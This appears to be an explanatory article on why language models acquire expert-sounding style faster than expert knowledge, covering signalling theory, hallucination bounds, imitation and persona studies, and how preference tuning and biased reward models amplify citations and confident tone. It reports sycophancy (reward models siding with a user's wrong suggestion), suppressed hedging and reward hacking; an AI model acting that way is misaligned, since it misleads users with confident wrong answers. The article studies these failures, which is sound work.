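# Signs of expertise that language models learn without the matching competence

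## What signs of expertise tell a reader, and how language models are trained

Language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Current models answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics and programming, very often correctly. Their answers read like a specialist's, with orderly structure, the right vocabulary, references and careful qualifications. Wrong answers can read the same way, so a reader who judges by style can't tell that they are wrong.

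Suppose a doctor asks what p = 0.03 means in the report of a drug trial. Here are two invented replies.

> Answer A: In the frequentist framework, p = 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis (the drug has no effect) were true, data at least this extreme would turn up about 3% of the time. In line with the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, readers should generally weigh the p-value alongside the effect size and its confidence interval.

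> Answer B: In the frequentist framework, p = 0.03 means that, given these data, the null hypothesis (the drug has no effect) has about a 3% chance of being true. In line with the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, readers should generally weigh the p-value alongside the effect size and its confidence interval.

Answer A is right. Answer B is wrong because it treats p as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians compute p by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so p alone cannot give that probability. The statement that answer B cites warns against this reading. Both answers otherwise have the same features. They name a school of statistics, explain a technical term, give an exact figure, cite a professional body, qualify a claim with "generally" and end with sensible advice.

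Each of these is an expertise marker, a surface feature of text that readers take as a sign of knowledge. The substance is the correct claims, sound reasoning and real support that the marker should indicate. Markers tend to come in sets, and a register is the vocabulary, tone and layout typical of one kind of writer, such as a physician or a lawyer.

### Why markers inform readers of human writing

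It is reasonable for readers to rely on signs of expertise. Checking a claim takes time and often requires knowledge the reader lacks, whereas a glance shows whether the writer handles the vocabulary. In human writing, that vocabulary is some evidence of expertise because experts find it easier to use than outsiders do. A pharmacologist uses the right term without thinking, while an outsider has to look it up and may still use it wrongly.

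The standard account of such signals is Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which analyzes employers who can observe applicants' education but not their ability before hiring. In the worked example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and does better by not studying and earning 1. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so studies. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, although in this example it adds nothing to anyone's productivity. The groups separate because education costs them different amounts. If it cost both the same, Spence points out, everyone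 would invest in it alike and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Spence counts time and mental strain among the costs, so his argument also applies to prose, and language models drastically reduce the time and effort that prose takes. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" to mean an observable action that certifies a hidden fact about a mind, such as what a person knows. The paper argues that AI can weaken these proofs by making such actions easier.

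Freelance work offers a fairly direct test. On the platform Freelancer.com, workers bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before the release of ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Generic qualities such as clear English and a professional tone, which a worker can reuse in every proposal, earned no statistically significant premium. By 2024 the premium on tailoring had dropped to about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

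Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found on the same platform that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool's launch. The fall came within the first month and was larger among experienced employers, who turned instead to workers' past records. These employers soon find out whether a job got done, but someone who reads a polished answer about a p-value may never find out that it was wrong, and can go on trusting a sign that no longer indicates competence.

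### What a marker is worth

A simple ratio captures how informative a marker is:

informativeness = P(marker | correct) / P(marker | wrong)

A marker's likelihood ratio is the share of correct answers that carry the marker divided by the share of wrong answers that carry it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct after the reader sees the marker equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

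In an invented pool of 200 answers, half are correct, so a reader starts with a 50% chance that any given answer is correct. If 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones cite a source, the ratio of those two rates is 4. Of the 100 answers with a citation, 80 are correct, so seeing a citation raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. If all the writers then use a tool that adds citations to 95% of answers, right or wrong, the ratio falls to 1. Now 190 answers have a citation and 95 of them are correct, so the reader's estimate stays at 50%. The share of correct answers with a citation has risen from 80% to 95%, but citations no longer help the reader identify correct answers because they are just as common in wrong ones.

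The ratio can also fall below 1. If 60% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones carry a marker, the ratio is 0.8, and a reader who gave an answer a 50% chance of being correct would lower that to about 44% after seeing the marker.

The first example ends at 80%, which is also the share of correct answers that have a citation, but the two figures match only because the example's numbers are so symmetrical. With a starting probability of 20%, a ratio of 4 leads to 50%. Treating the two figures as interchangeable repeats the mistake in answer B. If a model is right 95% of the time on some kind of question, a reader who knows this should start at 95%, and a marker with a ratio of 1 leaves that figure unchanged. A polished answer is then probably correct, but only because the model is usually right on such questions.

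*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) makes a related point in terms of complexity theory. Claiming that a model has a capability means little without specifying the evaluator who must distinguish the model from a system that really has it. A reader acting as the evaluator cannot tell the two apart by looking only at markers with a ratio of 1.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

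Science supplies a measured case of a marker that changed its meaning. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, gathered 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post before peer review, from the repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. The marker of interest was complex writing, which earlier research had linked to scientific merit. They scored abstracts with a reversed version of the Flesch Reading Ease formula:

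complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Long words weigh heavily here. An extra 0.2 syllables per word moves the score about as much as 17 extra words per sentence.

To identify authors who had used a language model, the team took abstracts from before ChatGPT, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them, and compared the word frequencies of the originals and rewrites. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in a later abstract a model had altered, and counted a paper as model-assisted if that share was above 10%. They measured merit by whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They also examined 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its referees' scores.

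The comparison of assisted and unassisted papers uses about 264,000 manuscripts from 2023 onwards. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected assistance, as traditionally expected, but with a lower chance among assisted papers. The reversal appeared in all three repositories and in the ICLR scores, and again when Kusumegi and colleagues measured syllables per word or promotional vocabulary instead of complexity. It was much weaker for sentence length alone.

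Regressions in the supplement to Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that, on arXiv, 20 extra points of complexity go with about 8% higher odds of publication for unassisted papers and about 16% lower odds for assisted ones. When the regression controls for field and month of posting, both differences shrink to roughly 4%, still in opposite directions. Because these differences are small, it seems safer to conclude that complex prose stopped being a good sign than that it became a reliable bad one.

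The study covers human authors who used models. Their ideas and data may have been entirely their own, so the study does not measure the accuracy of what a model asserts by itself. Publication is also a rough measure of merit, because a good paper still under review counts as a failure and referees follow fashions.

Detecting LLM assistance is even less precise. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) note that estimates based on rewritten text depend strongly on the prompt and model used for the rewriting. Two earlier studies of the same computer-science abstracts estimated the assisted share at 35% and 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues instead extrapolate each word's frequency from the years before ChatGPT and measure the excess. By that measure, 52% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of LLM assistance in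 2024, and 89% did in December 2025. If rates in other fields were similar, the "unassisted" papers in the preprint study must have included many assisted ones. Random errors would shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the true reversal would be larger than the reported one. But the errors may not be random, because the detector and the complexity score both depend on vocabulary. Kusumegi and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with an older model as the rewriter, and they found similar results.

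Some evidence points the other way. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared assisted and unassisted papers among 69,209 articles in health informatics. The assisted papers gathered early citations no more slowly and, on average, appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Citations measure attention more than quality, as the study acknowledges. All of these articles had also been published, so the finding is compatible with editors having rejected a large number of weak manuscripts. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions to the journal have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, mostly because of AI-generated text, and that editors reject the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to referees.

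### How developers train a language model

The authors of those preprints borrowed a model's prose. The model got it from training, which proceeds in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers assemble a very large body of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) at each position. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 3.0 for a probability of 5% and about 0.7 for 50%. Facts help with prediction, so the model learns a great deal of knowledge, along with the writing styles of the professions represented in the text. The result is called a base model. It will continue a clinical note or a legal brief, but it may well respond to a question with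 more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model behave more like an assistant. Developers write or collect example answers, and the model learns to imitate them, with the same penalty as before. If the examples have headings, technical terms and cautious closing remarks, the model learns those along with the content.

Preference tuning comes next and relies on comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Since raters cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, developers use their choices to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which also serves to rate chess players from the results of their games:

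P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. The reward model is trained with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 1.31, and training adjusts the reward model to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order. Developers then tune the assistant towards answers with high scores, often with a further penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

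The formula does not include correctness. The score r_A stands for whatever led raters to choose A, and in practice reward models learn to give higher scores to markers of expertise as well as to substance. If raters do not know the definition of a p-value and choose each of the two answers half the time, the best-fitting scores are equal, and tuning pushes the model towards neither. A signal in Spence's sense needs a difference in how hard it is to produce, and there is none here, because a model needs about as many tokens to write answer B as answer A.

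Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers use AI judges, language models that grade or compare answers, for much of the work. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions the main side effects". Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass tests. With any of these methods, reward hacking can occur, which means that the model finds ways to raise its score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or even while making it worse.

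The last term is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. If a model attaches 80% confidence to 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A program that answers true-or-false questions by coin toss and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Most answers don't include a percentage and show confidence only in their wording, through hedges such as "may" or "the evidence suggests". Hedges are markers too, but an informative hedge should have a ratio below 1 because it should appear more often in wrong answers. The hedge "generally" appears in both answers A and B, so it does not distinguish between them.

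## How imitation teaches expert style more readily than expert knowledge

Suppose a model in pretraining reaches the unfinished sentence "Long-term use of this drug is associated with an increased". The text continues with "risk of" and then the name of a side effect, and training makes each word a little more probable. The model can learn to predict "risk of" without any pharmacology, because sentences about thousands of other drugs continue the same way. Those sentences help only a little with predicting the side effect, which requires knowledge of this particular drug.

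In a hypothetical collection of 100 million texts, the phrase "an increased risk of" would appear 2 million times if one text in 50 contained it, and the side effect would appear 10 times if one text in 10 million mentioned it. Raising a token's probability from 5% to 50% lowers the logarithmic penalty by about 2.3 per occurrence. Over the whole collection, that adds up to 4.6 million for a word in the phrase and 23 for the side effect, so training to reduce the total penalty gains far more from the phrase.

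Models learn common facts well, and practice on one case helps with the next when facts follow a pattern, as sums do. Imitation teaches expert style more readily than expert knowledge when few texts state a fact and nothing else implies it. Experts in a profession use the same register for all its topics, even the rarest, so a model can write about an obscure drug as fluently as about aspirin while being right much less often.

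### Rare facts and plausible guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong but plausible for a computer scientist's dissertation.

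Their explanation compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a pool in which half the statements are true and half are errors, and use the language model to sort them: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. With 364 wrong dates for each birthday, |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's own output and the training text fall above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones must therefore write some false ones.

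Birthdays are hard to sort because other people's birthdays reveal nothing about a missing one. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations that have turned up exactly once approximates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The once-seen facts work as a gauge of all the birthdays that the text never mentions. The exact bound for a share s of once-seen facts among N training examples, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

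error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 20%, |E| = 364 and N = 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving 18% minus δ.

These errors are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise replies "I don't know", never states a falsehood, though it imitates human text poorly. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, but they argue that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" hinder this. The theorem also covers only some errors. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that appear more than once, so invented references to well-known publications need another explanation.

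### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model guess more. The people who write the example answers know things that the base model never learned. When training rewards the model for reproducing an answer that relies on this knowledge, it may learn the fact, but it may also learn to assert things it has no basis for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this older conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, using short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out which answers the model already had, they asked it each question with 10 different prompts and collected the top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, and 36% of the facts were unknown by this test. They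 then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had absorbed few of them. Longer training did absorb them, and accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

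accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. When the model was fine-tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after full training. Accuracy also dropped on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning set, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of answering without support.

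In another run, where half the facts were unknown, the team replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions but got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% before the change, and further training no longer reduced this accuracy. Of all the questions, it got about 36% right instead of 43%, and about 22% wrong instead of 57%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

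The experiment used one model and answers a few words long, so the figures may not apply to full explanations. Later work supports the general finding. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, in which tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same way that their tuning data had answered unfamiliar questions. They also report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, chose tuning examples to match what the model had learned in pretraining. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism in which tuning on new facts makes the names used as answers more probable, even in unrelated contexts.

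### Copying ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers tried to build a cheap equivalent of ChatGPT by fine-tuning smaller open models on its answers, and some reported that they had nearly matched it. They were in effect running a large experiment in learning from an expert's finished prose. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment under controlled conditions. It used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The imitation data came from about 50,000 conversations users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. The largest training set had 150 million tokens.

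About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which answer came from which model. They rated about 70% of the best copy's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers had left out coding prompts because the workers could not judge the answers reliably.

On tests with known answers, however, broad imitation left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and more imitation data did not help. The tests included exam questions from many subjects, factual questions and programming tasks. The table compares some of the stylistic measurements with accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers can be found in Wikipedia.

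| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After broad imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT used one | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT had one | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on Natural Questions (13-billion model) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The ChatGPT figures for lists and summaries come from comparing two of its own answers to the same prompt, so they show roughly how closely a copy could match ChatGPT. Tone was the quickest to learn, reaching 99% with 20 million tokens, the smallest amount of data in this comparison.

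One prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a program by reward. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and had a short overview, a list of differences and a summary. It included the point that a second component, the critic, makes learning more stable by estimating how good a situation is. The copy's answer had the same layout and assured tone, but it included the false claim that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who knows this will spot the mistake at once, but most of the crowd workers probably did not know it.

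Imitation did work when it was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the manner of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. Accuracy rose from 17% to 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 27% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gain closed well over half of its gap to ChatGPT. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer and the new examples were short. Format may also explain some of the losses after broad imitation, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. That explanation makes the losses less alarming, but it doesn't account for the actor-critic answer.

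Increasing the size of the base model, by contrast, steadily improved accuracy. The team concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps bring them out. The experiment is more than three years old and used small models, so it is weak evidence of how accurate current systems are, but it clearly shows that a model's style can improve without a matching gain in accuracy.

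### How much tuning changes besides style

The broader claim is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to the hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches it which format to use. They supported the hypothesis by tuning a competitive assistant on just 1,000 examples. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews related evidence, including work in which fine-tuning changed the model's confidence in its responses but not where it stored facts.

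If tuning changed only style, and style had no effect on correctness, restyling a base model should not improve its answers. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried restyling a LLaMA 2 base model. They froze every layer except the last, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, and retrained that layer to match the output of the tuned chat version. They call whatever this layer can learn superficial, because it changes the choice of words but not the processing in the earlier layers.

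On average, the restyled models recovered 58% of the chat version's improvement on grade-school math problems and 78% of its improvement in truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy was 3.7% in the base version, 14.0% after restyling and 23.0% in the full chat version.

One of the problems shows why a change of format can help. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. The restyled model stated what it had to find, then wrote a line for each item and correctly got $204, $160 and $330. Writing out the steps helps because the model predicts each new line from the text so far, including its own intermediate results. The restyled model then added these results up to $894 instead of $694. The structure had improved its reasoning, but the final answer was still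 wrong and looked far more trustworthy than $203.

It is debatable whether a change confined to the last layer is the right meaning of "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information a model needs for a task:

C(T at level d, given model M) = length of the shortest program that uses M and scores at least d on T

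On this definition, the hypothesis is true if short programs with access to a pretrained model are enough for many hard tasks. No one can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. For Olmo3-32B, an open base model, a 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on the same kind of math problems. Without such a program, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs consisted mostly of a compressed prompt with a few worked examples.

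These results support the view that the ability was already there. They do not show that tuning changes only style, since a few hundred bytes changed the answers from mostly wrong to mostly right. Gekhman and colleagues had similarly found that their model did best after tuning on facts it had previously got right only some of the time, so the content of the examples mattered even when it was not new.

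Training on wrong answers can also bring out a model's knowledge. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained two add-ons for Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on correct answers to school science questions and one on incorrect answers. They scored each option in a test question by subtracting its log-probability under the second add-on from its log-probability under the first. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Using the second add-on as well raised it to 81%, and most of that gain came from the first few hundred wrong answers. The correct examples made the right option more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones.

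Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge but plausible alternatives obscured it, and that tuning can teach a preference for accuracy as well as a style. This fits the frequency argument, since a plausible wrong answer shares nearly all its wording with a right one. The second add-on may instead have partly learned how test writers word their wrong options, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because it still helped, though less, when the researchers trained it on irrelevant text from another test. The method only ranks given answers, and its two-part design makes it hard to write new ones.

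Style and substance are even harder to separate in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models, token by token. The models differed mostly on words like "wait", "perhaps" and "let", and these differences clustered at the start of sentences. By the usual criterion they are stylistic. Yet when the large model began sentences and a small one took over, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on demanding math and science tests. An opening such as "wait" can lead the model to check its previous step, which can affect whether the answer is right.

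### Asking a model to act as an expert

Users can also prompt a model to sound like an expert, for example by telling it "You are an experienced cardiologist". This prompt adds no medical facts, so any gain in accuracy must come from better use of the knowledge the model already has.

The evidence for such a gain is mixed. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models. Expert personas did better in their own field than personas with other expertise, but across a broad field they generally did worse than no persona. A larger follow-up, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), tested nine open models on 27 tasks and found more favorable results. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. However, Gemma-2-27B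 got worse on 22% of the tasks when it played a highly specialized expert, twice as many as it improved on. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35/36 probability of totaling at least 3, but got the same question wrong when told to be a math expert. On open-ended tasks scored by an AI judge, long personas improved results in writing, information extraction and science but hurt coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to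 a structured format closer to what the judge expected, not to any new knowledge.

Differences in models, wording and tests may explain why these studies disagree about accuracy. The effect on presentation is more consistent. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Simply telling the model to be an expert in the field raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More detailed roles, tailored to each question, raised depth to 3.92 and lowered clarity to 4.55, with accuracy at 4.01.

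Detailed roles gave the best overall scores in medicine and psychology, where many questions asked for advice and the answers became more cautious. Leaving out the role worked better for explanations of concepts. The answers with detailed roles were also longer and often contained more caveats and specialist terms, so the judge may have scored them higher for depth partly because of those features.

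## How preference tuning rewards the signs of expertise

A model learns an expert style by imitation and can use it in right and wrong answers alike. Preference tuning changes how often the model uses that style, depending on which answers raters prefer. Suppose a rater has a few minutes to choose between answer B about the p-value and a plain version of answer A, which has the right definition but no citation or closing advice. A rater who doesn't know the definition will probably pick answer B, which is wrong but looks better supported.

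### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A simple formula for the score that a reward model learns from such choices is

r(x, y) = a · substance + b · marker

Here x is the question and y is the answer. In the simplest case, substance is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and marker is 1 if the answer has, for example, a citation and 0 if it doesn't. The weights a and b depend on the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, b = 0.2 means that raters pick the answer with the citation 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. If a = 0.15, they pick the correct answer 54% of the time when both answers have a citation or neither does. Raters who spotted the error in 7 or 8 pairs out of 100 and guessed on the rest would do about as well.

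A reward model can learn a large b even from raters who ignore markers. In the invented pool of 200 answers from the first section, 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones cite a source. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one and always choose the correct one. Only the correct answer has a citation in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), and only the wrong answer has one in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). So when just one of the two has a citation, that one is correct 16 times out of 17. A reward model that cannot check the claims can still predict most of these choices from the citations, and its best-fitting b is ln 16, or about 2.8.

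Developers then tune the language model against these scores. The usual name for the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the penalty for moving away from the starting point is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the new probabilities to the old ones, the best possible result is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the model before tuning and π is the model after. A small β allows large changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same kind of objective but defines β so that a larger value means stronger optimization.

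With β = 0.1, a marker that adds 0.2 to the reward multiplies the odds of an otherwise equal answer by e², or about 7.4. If the model used to include the citation half the time, it now does so 88% of the time. Raters preferred the marker by only 55 to 45, but dividing the reward by β raises those odds to the tenth power. Correctness adds 0.15, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, so a wrong answer with the marker gains more than a right answer without it.

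A correct answer with the marker still gets the highest score. If all four combinations start out equally likely, tuning raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 82%. But when the model cannot answer a question, tuning has no correct answer to make more likely and can only add the marker. The formula applies to each question separately, so a high score on an easy question doesn't reduce the markers on a hard one.

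Suppose that the model always answers half of the questions in the invented pool correctly and always gets the other half wrong, and that b = 0.2. Its accuracy stays at 50% regardless of the tuning.

| | Before tuning | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a citation | 80% | 97% | 99.5% |
| Wrong answers with a citation | 20% | 65% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of a citation | 4 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
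| Share of cited answers that are correct | 80% | 60% | 52% |

Before tuning, a citation was a sign that the answer was right, because the model used citations mostly when it knew the answer. Tuning adds citations where they were missing, mainly in wrong answers. Real training only approximates the formula because developers stop after a limited number of steps, so the example is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

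### What current reward models reward

Researchers can measure such weights by changing one feature of an answer and comparing the scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five public reward models this way. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one of those ranked first on RewardBench2, a test of whether reward models score better answers higher. The fourth comes from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older 2023 model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

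The test for length bias used grade-school math problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. Padding leaves the solution correct, so a sound reward model would choose the padded version over the incorrect answer as often as it chooses the short one. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of normal length but chose the padded correct answers at a high rate, which means it was mostly rewarding length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A model tuned against one of these would learn to be brief, even if that made its answers somewhat less correct.

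The bias against hedges was more uniform. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. Ideally, a reward model that can do the task would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. Instead, all five models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy at picking it dropped by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for leaving out hedges everywhere, including in wrong answers, where they would help a reader most.

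In a related test, researchers labeled each correct answer with low, medium or high confidence and noted which version the reward models scored highest. They then checked whether the top-scoring label tended to be higher on questions where the models had ranked the correct answer first. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

They also tested sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's mistaken suggestion. They kept only the questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The table shows how often the reward model switched to the user's wrong answer, and the confidence results before and after a repair explained below.

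| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Confidence correlation | Best correlation after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Because of the selection, each reward model could identify the correct answer. The errors in the first column occurred because the user's suggestion outweighed it.

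Fein and colleagues found two new biases. The position of an answer in a list changed the results by 2% to 28%. The reward models also responded to the writing style of particular language models. To measure this, the researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model reads like that model's own writing. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Developers who collect training comparisons from existing chatbots may therefore be teaching a reward model to recognize those chatbots' writing styles.

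### Removing one direction

The repair changes the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers that it computes from an answer and then converts into a score. Fein and colleagues average this state over answers that have a feature, such as the hedge, and subtract the average over the same answers without it. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. For any new answer with state h, they remove the part that lies along p:

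h_new = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the new state has no component along p. For example, if p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the new state is (0, 4). The score can then no longer depend on that direction, and the reward model doesn't need to be retrained.

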